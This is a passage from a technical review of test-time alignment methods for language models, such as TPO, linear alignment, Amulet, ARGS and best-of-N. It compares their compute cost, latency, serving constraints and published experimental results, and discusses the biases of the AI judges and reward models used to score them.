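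| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 minutes |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 minutes |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 minutes |

ARGS took 16 times as long as plain sampling, and FaRMA took 2.5 times as long. On a dialogue task, a FaRMA reward model half the size of the language model cut the total time from 5 minutes to 3. *LLMdoctor* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a small model scores all the next tokens in one pass while the large model computes its own probabilities.

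Speculative sampling offers another saving. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a draft model that has had preference training and a large model that has not. The usual acceptance rule is designed to reproduce the large model's output distribution, so it would reject most of the trained draft model's tokens. For OPT-6.7B, preference training the draft model lowered the acceptance rate from 33% to 8%. The paper's new rule compares the large model with the draft model from before that training, so it doesn't penalise a token just because the training made it more probable. If the trained draft model is exactly optimal for some reward, the method samples from the optimal policy for the large model.

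For a 128-token answer from Llama-3-8B, this method took 10.7 seconds, compared with 6.5 for plain decoding, 45.7 for CARDS and 58.0 for best-of-10. Best-of-10 took nearly nine times as long as plain decoding, which suggests that the program didn't generate the ten answers in parallel. Doing so would shorten the wait and reduce this method's speedup over best-of-10. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) kept the reward model and added a small draft model, which cut the total delay by up to 28% on reasoning tests.

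### When TPO costs more than training

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO on their 70-billion-parameter model takes 9.3 PFLOPs per query, where one PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and that DPO training on 64,000 examples takes 72,840 PFLOPs. They say a query uses less than 0.01% of the computation that training does, but by their figures it uses 0.013%. TPO would use as much computation as the training after about 7,800 queries. A service that handles 1,000 queries a day would reach that number in eight days, while one person who asks 20 questions a day would need more than a year.

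Both estimates can be checked with the rule of thumb that a forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token. A text of 4,096 tokens, the maximum length in the TPO estimate, then takes 0.57 PFLOPs, so 9.3 PFLOPs is enough for about 16 such texts. That covers the 15 answers but is not quite enough for the four critique texts as well. Real answers are usually much shorter and would take less compute.

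In training, a forward and backward pass together take about three times as much compute as a forward pass alone, and DPO also needs a forward pass through the original model. For 64,000 texts of 2,048 tokens, the total is about 73,400 PFLOPs, almost the published figure. But each DPO example contains two answers, so the true total could be up to twice as high if both were 2,048 tokens long.

The published figure also appears to omit the compute used to generate the training data. Li and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, or 320,000 in total. At 2,048 tokens each, generating them would take about 92,000 PFLOPs, more than the training itself. Including this compute would raise the break-even point to about 17,700 queries.

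Counting operations also understates how long TPO takes to run. Training processes whole texts in parallel and keeps a graphics card busy, while generation produces one token at a time and spends much of the time reading weights. A PFLOP of generation therefore usually takes longer than a PFLOP of training. The break-even point is probably between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of queries, though the uncertain lengths could move it further.

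For any method that leaves the weights unchanged, the calculation is

break-even number of queries = cost of training / extra cost per query

A retrained model also has to write an answer, so a method's extra computation is only what it adds to an ordinary answer. Subtracting the computation for one ordinary answer from TPO's 9.3 PFLOPs raises the original break-even point only from 7,800 queries to about 8,300. Linear alignment adds one pass per token, or 0.57 PFLOPs for an answer of maximum length, so it would break even after about 127,000 queries. These figures compare only computation, not the quality of the answers.

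The break-even point between TPO and retraining applies to each preference separately. If 1,000 users each want a different style, retraining the full model for each of them takes 1,000 training runs, and TPO uses less computation until the average user has asked thousands of questions. If a preference changes every month, the count of questions starts over with each change.

### Delay before the first word

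Plain decoding, linear alignment and Amulet can show each token as soon as they choose it. ARGS can too, since it keeps only one text, but it must run the reward model before showing each token. A beam search that keeps several partial answers can safely show only their shared opening, because it may still drop any of them. Best-of-N shows nothing until the answers are complete and scored.

TPO has the longest wait because its steps depend on one another. Even if the model writes each group of five answers in parallel, two rounds (D = 2) require seven stages in a row, one for the initial answers and three for each round. At 300 tokens per stage and 21.3 milliseconds per token, the user would wait about 45 seconds for the first word. The 70-billion-parameter models that benefited most from TPO would need faster hardware to match that time. Showing the last revision as the model writes it wouldn't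 be safe, because an earlier answer may score higher.

### Serving many users at once

Companies that run language models usually process many users' texts together in a batch, which removes much of the advantage linear alignment has when serving a single user. Its second pass adds almost no time when the graphics card has spare capacity, but a large batch uses that capacity for other users' answers. With a full batch, linear alignment could cut the number of answers per second by almost half.

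Extra work per token can slow generation more when the batch is larger. DoLa, a related method, compares the logits from different layers of one model. In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026), it raised the time per token by 3% with a batch of 4 texts, from 6.03 to 6.21 milliseconds. With a batch of 128, it cut total output by 27%, from 4,578 to 3,362 tokens per second. The larger test also used different graphics cards and longer texts, so batch size may not explain the whole change. But *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports the same pattern for programs that force a model's output to follow a formal grammar. As the batch grows, the model's own time per token falls, so any extra work per token makes up more of the total.

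Memory also limits the number of users. The card in the Amulet study had room for 21,000 cached tokens, enough for 21 conversations of 1,000 tokens under plain decoding, 10 under linear alignment and one under beam search of width 16. Programs can save memory in best-of-N and beam search by storing the cache for a shared question or opening only once. Linear alignment can't do this because its two inputs differ from the preference prompt onwards.

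### What a hosted model has to provide

Someone who uses a model through a company's interface can only apply methods that work with what the interface returns.

| Method | What the interface must provide |
|---|---|
| Preference prompt, best-of-N, TPO | Text |
| Chunk-level beam search | Text, and a way to continue a partial answer |
| Likelihood beam search, ARGS | Log-probabilities of the most probable next tokens, and a way to continue a partial answer |
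| REAR | Log-probabilities of the tokens in a given answer, with and without the preference prompt |
| Linear alignment, Amulet | Logits or log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, and a way to continue a partial answer |

If an interface returns log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, a program could request them with and without the preference prompt, then apply linear alignment to the tokens that appear in both lists. This approximation could miss a token that the prompt makes much more probable. It would also be slow, because the program has to choose each token before requesting the next. A 300-token answer would take 600 requests, two for each token, and the company might charge for processing the whole text again each time.

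Best-of-N and TPO need far fewer requests, but the user has to run a reward model or pay for access to one. The second reward model in the TPO study has 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone need about 16 GB, more than the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model in the Amulet timings.

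## What the experiments show when the methods are compared

No published study appears to compare beam search, linear alignment and TPO with one another. The paper introducing each method compares it with a few alternatives, and the papers use different models, questions and judges.

### Linear alignment against training and best-of-N

Gao and colleagues compared linear alignment with best-of-N and two kinds of preference training, DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF). The training used all 161,000 samples in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo compared each method's answers with the same model's answers without any of these methods. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses, and the percentage of wins excluding ties.

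| Method | Vicuna-7B: win / tie / lose | Wins without ties | Mistral-7B: win / tie / lose | Wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear alignment | 40.9 / 40.1 / 19.0 | 68% | 35.2 / 45.9 / 18.9 | 65% |
| PPO | 32.4 / 50.8 / 16.8 | 66% | 36.1 / 46.4 / 17.5 | 67% |
| DPO | 31.3 / 45.1 / 23.6 | 57% | 28.8 / 52.2 / 19.0 | 60% |
| Best-of-16 | 48.7 / 28.4 / 22.9 | 68% | 39.2 / 40.9 / 19.9 | 66% |
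| Best-of-50 | 48.6 / 30.2 / 21.2 | 70% | 32.9 / 50.3 / 16.8 | 66% |

On both models, best-of-16 has the most wins against the untreated version. But when Gao and colleagues compared linear alignment directly with best-of-N, linear alignment did at least as well. They attribute the difference to how GPT-4 judges the answers. Best-of-N and the untreated model draw from the same distribution, so their answers tend to differ in one clear respect, and GPT-4 can easily pick a winner. Answers from two different policies each have their own strengths, so GPT-4 declares more ties.

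The Vicuna results fit this explanation. Best-of-16 had far fewer ties than linear alignment, but both won 68% of the comparisons that had a winner. The Mistral results fit it less well, because best-of-50 had more ties than linear alignment. With ties left out, every method except DPO won between 65% and 70% of its comparisons on both models, so this test hardly separates those methods.

DPO may have done badly because of its training data. Gao and colleagues say that Vicuna and Mistral already wrote much better answers than the preferred ones in HH-RLHF, so the models could learn little from that data. The result is therefore weak evidence that DPO would do badly with better data.

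The table also omits an obvious baseline, putting the same list of principles in an ordinary prompt. In the separate Mistral test described earlier, the prompt alone produced more than half of linear alignment's net gain.

The highest possible win rate for best-of-N against the original model is N/(N + 1), according to a result cited in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025). If the model writes N answers for the search and one more as the opponent, each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the search cannot beat the opponent in 1 case out of N + 1. The limit is 94% for best-of-16 and 98% for best-of-50.

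Counting each tie as half a win, best-of-16 had a win rate of only 63% on Vicuna, and best-of-50 had 64%. Tripling the number of samples made almost no difference, which suggests that the reward model's rankings often differed from GPT-4's. A reward model that matched GPT-4's judgments more closely could have given best-of-N a much higher win rate.

### The personal preference test

The second test in the linear alignment study used the multiple-choice questions described earlier, in which a model picks the answer that suits a particular user.

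| Model | Ordinary accuracy | With linear alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.1% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| ChatGPT | 76.6% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | not tested |

Linear alignment brought Mistral level with the ChatGPT of the time. The gain may be one percentage point larger than the table shows, because Mistral's total without linear alignment is printed as 66.1%, probably a misprint. Its scores in the five subject areas imply 65.1%. All the other totals match the subject scores if the dataset has 548 questions. The paper's text gives 536, but Zhang and colleagues also counted 548 when they used the dataset for Amulet.

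The two Llama-2 chat models gained much less. Both had already been through RLHF, and Gao and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that strong training towards general helpfulness and harmlessness makes a model less responsive to individual wishes. The gain for Llama-2-7B-Chat is also close to what chance could produce, since the standard error of a difference between two independent runs of this size is about 3 points. With linear alignment, Llama-2-13B-Chat's score on technology questions fell from 56.2% to 54.2%, a difference of only one question out of 48.

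GPT-4 wrote most of the questions and all of the answers in this test, so its score of 91.1% may partly reflect how easily it recognises distinctions it drew itself. A model taking the test also only has to recognise a suitable answer, which is easier than writing one.

### Amulet, linear alignment and 16-beam search

The Amulet study is the main source of results comparing beam search with linear alignment. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on four sets of 548 to 3,845 questions each, asking for creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers, for a total of 64 settings. In each setting they compared plain decoding, the preference prompt, beam search of width 16, linear alignment and Amulet. They scored the answers with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that rates how well an answer follows its instructions.

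Amulet had the highest average score in 75% of the settings, linear alignment in 20%, beam search in 3% and the preference prompt in 2%. Plain decoding never came first. A lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 0.16 in these percentages, so the average scores are more informative. The next table shows the published scores averaged over the four question sets and four preferences.

| Model | Plain decoding | Preference prompt | 16-beam search | Linear alignment | Amulet |
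|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Linear alignment beats beam search on all four models. Amulet has a large lead over linear alignment only on Llama-3.1-8B, where it comes first in all 16 settings. Amulet and linear alignment are almost level on Mistral and Qwen2.

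Amulet's rounds add up to a linear step with a fixed multiplier, so comparing it with linear alignment largely means comparing two strengths of amplification and two starting points. Linear alignment might have done better or worse with another step size.

### What the 16-beam baseline measures

The beam search in this study used the Transformers library's generation function and ranked partial answers by probability alone, without a reward model.

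The scores suggest that the beam search included the preference prompt. When the goal was sycophantic answers, for example, Llama-2-7B scored 0.34 on one question set with plain decoding, 0.41 with the prompt and 0.45 with beam search. Searching for probable text would be unlikely to make the answers more sycophantic without a prompt requesting sycophancy.

The baseline searches harder for the most probable answer to a prompted question, which added about 0.01 to the prompt's average score on the four main models. This result is little evidence about reward-guided beam search, which looks for high-reward answers. In the AlpacaEval tests described earlier, only the reward-guided kind clearly improved on ordinary sampling. The Amulet study's comparison of linear alignment with beam search therefore applies mainly to the kind that looks for probable answers.

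Results on other model sizes were less consistent. On Llama-3.2-1B, beam search scored highest of the five methods for concise and uplifting answers. On the smaller Qwen2-0.5B, it lowered the score for concise answers from 0.34 with the prompt alone to 0.19. On Llama-2-70B, beam search scored almost the same as the prompt alone, while linear alignment and Amulet still scored higher.

*T-POP* comes closer to a test of reward guidance against linear alignment. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T-POP*, reused three of the four main models, the same four question sets and the same four preferences, with 16-beam search, linear alignment and Amulet as baselines. Their own method adds a reward to the probability of each candidate token, much as ARGS does, but it learns the reward from one user's choices:

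1. Write two answers at once. The first follows the current estimate of the user's taste, and the second also favours tokens whose reward is uncertain.
2. Ask the user which answer is better.
3. Retrain a small reward network on all the choices so far, and use it for the next question.

Qu and colleagues report that T-POP did significantly better than the baselines and improved as it collected more of the user's choices. T-POP also had more information than the baselines, since linear alignment and Amulet learn nothing from one question to the next. GPT-4o simulated the user and was also one of the two judges, so part of the gain may come from T-POP learning that judge's preferences. The result supports reward guidance that adapts to feedback, but it doesn't show how a fixed, general-purpose reward model would compare with linear alignment.

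### Where Amulet does worse

Zhang and colleagues repeated the main test with requests for sycophantic, formal, pleasant and complex answers. Amulet came first in 37 of these 64 settings, linear alignment in 21 and beam search in 6. Across both sets of preferences, Amulet came first in 85 of the 128 settings, linear alignment in 34, beam search in 8 and the preference prompt in 1.

Amulet scored below plain decoding in eight of the 128 settings. Seven of these were on Qwen2-7B: complex answers on all four question sets, verbose answers on two and pleasant answers on one. The largest drop was from 0.37 to 0.33, on the Personal questions, and the next largest was from 0.39 to 0.36, for complex answers. Linear alignment scored below plain decoding in only one setting, by 0.01, but its average gain was smaller than Amulet's.

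GPT-4o judged Amulet more favourably than the reward model did. In each comparison, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers to the same question or declared a tie. Amulet won more often than it lost for every model and preference on the three question sets tested. Its weakest result on the Personal questions was for concise answers from Llama-2-7B, where it won 47% of comparisons, tied 21% and lost 32%.

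The two measures differ most clearly for Qwen2-7B. ArmoRM gave Amulet and linear alignment almost the same average score, but GPT-4o rated Amulet higher in 62.2% of comparisons on the Personal questions. The measures also differ on where Amulet is weakest. Among the first four preferences, it did worst on verbose answers according to ArmoRM and on concise answers according to GPT-4o.

Other teams have got weaker results when they reran Amulet. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who developed REAR, used the Amulet team's code to run linear alignment and Amulet on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaged over their five measures, linear alignment scored about 2% above greedy choice with an ordinary preference prompt, and Amulet scored less than 1% above it. On Ping-Pong, a test of role-playing in long conversations, the prompt alone scored 2.97, linear alignment 3.01 and Amulet 2.87. Both methods ran out of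 memory when the researchers added many extra turns to a conversation, so they have no results for long texts.

Amulet trailed the plain prompt in the MATO tests, which is consistent with the other results. Together, the reruns suggest that Amulet's large lead on Llama-3.1-8B doesn't extend to other models and tasks, and that a plain prompt is harder to beat than the original study implied, perhaps because newer models follow instructions better.

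### TPO against best-of-N

TPO with no rounds of revision is the same as best-of-N, so comparing the two tests whether revision uses computation better than further sampling does. Li and colleagues compared TPO at its usual setting, which produces 15 answers, with the best of 30 and the best of 60 answers sampled without revision. They drew 100 random questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 choose the better answer. TPO won 65.2% of the time against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60.

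The count of 15 excludes TPO's critiques and the longer prompts it needs for revision. Unless those critiques were very long, TPO still generated less text than best-of-30, so the comparison is not unfair to best-of-N in that respect.

Two other doubts, about sample size and answer length, are more serious. If the 100 questions were the whole sample, the standard error is about 5 points, and the lead over best-of-60 could be chance. If there were 100 from each source, the standard error is about 3 points, and the lead is less likely to be chance. TPO also tends to make answers longer, while best-of-N picks from answers of the model's usual length, and Li and colleagues report no length correction for this comparison. A useful control would be best-of-N with a prompt that asks for more examples and practical tips, since TPO's written instructions often ask for these.

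### TPO against token-by-token guidance

Wang and colleagues' study of textual model predictive control is one of the few that directly compare TPO with reward guidance during writing. The translation test described earlier also included ARGS and GenARM, on passages of up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers trained a reward model on complete translations for ARGS and a token-level reward model on the same data for GenARM. The table gives the automatic quality scores.

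| Method | Into English | Into Russian | Into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| ARGS | 64.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |
| GenARM | 61.2 | 55.7 | 61.0 |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| TPO, four rounds | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.5 | 89.1 | 93.5 |

TPO performs far better than both token-level methods in all three languages. ARGS left between 32% and 40% of sentences without a counterpart in the other language, compared with 4% to 10% for ordinary translation. Wang and colleagues blame the length of the texts, since a reward model can't reliably predict which early token will lead to a good passage hundreds of tokens later.

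TPO beats best-of-60 by 8 points in Russian and 5 in German, but trails it by 2 in English. Fine-tuning on the same preference data beats TPO in two of the three languages.

In the study's second task, the researchers compared their method with TPO on 1,024 questions from HH-RLHF whose preferred answers were especially long. With ten calls to the language model each, their method matched or beat TPO, which needed about twice as many calls to reach the same scores. The reward model that guided the methods also produced the scores, so they measure how efficiently each method raises that reward and are weaker evidence of answer quality.

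ARGS and GenARM keep only one partial answer. A beam search that keeps several and scores them in larger chunks should be less affected by a single misleading score, and it did better than ARGS in several of the tests described earlier. The translation results therefore don't show how TPO compares with reward-guided beam search.

### Why the separate results can't be chained

No published study appears to compare TPO with linear alignment, or with a reward-guided search that keeps several partial answers, on the same preference task. Results against best-of-N allow only an indirect comparison. Linear alignment performed about as well as best-of-N, and TPO with 15 answers beat best-of-60, which might suggest that TPO would beat linear alignment.

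This reasoning fails even if every result is correct, because win rates need not be transitive. Suppose a judge ranks the answers from three methods to three questions:

| Question | Best answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TPO | Best-of-N | Linear alignment |
| 2 | Best-of-N | Linear alignment | TPO |
| 3 | Linear alignment | TPO | Best-of-N |

TPO beats best-of-N on two questions out of three, best-of-N beats linear alignment on two out of three, and linear alignment beats TPO on two out of three, so these results don't rank the three methods. The Vicuna results have a milder form of this problem, since best-of-16 had more wins than linear alignment against the untreated model but no advantage in a direct comparison.

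The best-of-N baseline also varies between studies, because it depends on its reward model, the variety of the language model's answers and the judge. Gao and colleagues used it with 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and questions from HH-RLHF. Li and colleagues mostly used models of 22 to 70 billion parameters and included harder questions. Model size matters a great deal for TPO, as its failure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed.

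The methods also had different goals. Amulet and linear alignment optimized for a stated preference, such as brevity, and ArmoRM scored how well they met it. TPO optimized for the score from a general reward model. An answer full of extra examples can win on Arena-Hard but fail a user who asked for two lines.

A direct test would give all the methods the same model, preference prompts and limit on computing time. The model would need to be large enough for TPO to work and open enough to provide the logits that linear alignment needs, such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The baselines would have to include best-of-N with the same preference prompt, because any method that can't beat it adds complexity without benefit.

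### Reward models and AI judges as measures

Almost all of these results depend on automatic judges, and several of those judges also contributed to the methods they evaluated. GPT-4 generated the general principles for linear alignment, and GPT-4 Turbo then judged which answers were better. Linear alignment may have benefited from following principles that reflected the judge's preferences, an advantage that PPO and DPO didn't have.

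Gao and colleagues also checked the results with people. Three annotators compared each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the result counted as a tie if all three disagreed. The human percentages were mostly close to GPT-4's, differing by at most 4 points. That supports the overall figures, though the annotators and GPT-4 could still have disagreed about many individual answers. The Amulet and TPO comparisons rely on reward models and AI judges.

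Length is the best-documented bias. On AlpacaEval 2.0, about three quarters of the apparent gain from the largest TPO setting disappears after correcting for length. The judge's prompt in the linear alignment study includes an instruction to ignore length, but that doesn't guarantee that length has no effect on the judgments.

The Amulet study has the opposite problem, because a limit on new tokens cut off some answers. In the published example of a verbose answer about travel scams, every method's text breaks off mid-sentence. The limit hides how much more each method would have written, so this part of the test mostly rewards an elaborate style. GPT-4o was also told to choose the answer that fits the preference "without including unnecessary or irrelevant details", which conflicts with a request for verbosity.

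The distorted Amulet answers described earlier came from Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which Amulet had the best score in every setting. Strong amplification makes the requested style very easy to recognise, and an automatic judge may reward that more than a reader would. Rating correctness and fluency separately would show how much quality is lost in getting the higher scores.

ArmoRM and similar models may also not recognise individual taste well. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used four general reward models, including ArmoRM, to choose among up to 64 answers. It compared each chosen answer with a reference text for that user using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on words that appear in the same order in both texts. On news texts, choosing among 64 answers was no better than taking a single one, and scores changed by at most 0.005. On scholarly texts and tweets, most of the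 reward models lowered the score, by up to 0.038. On three sets of questions with long answers, none of the four beat a single answer. A ranking model trained for personalisation did better than all four on all nine datasets, so good candidates were available but the general reward models failed to pick them.

Word overlap is also a crude measure, since two answers can suit the same person in different words. In the Amulet study, scoring answers with ArmoRM was easier because the prompt given to ArmoRM included the request for a concise or creative answer. Its scores are more believable for such stated preferences than they would be for preferences the user never expressed.
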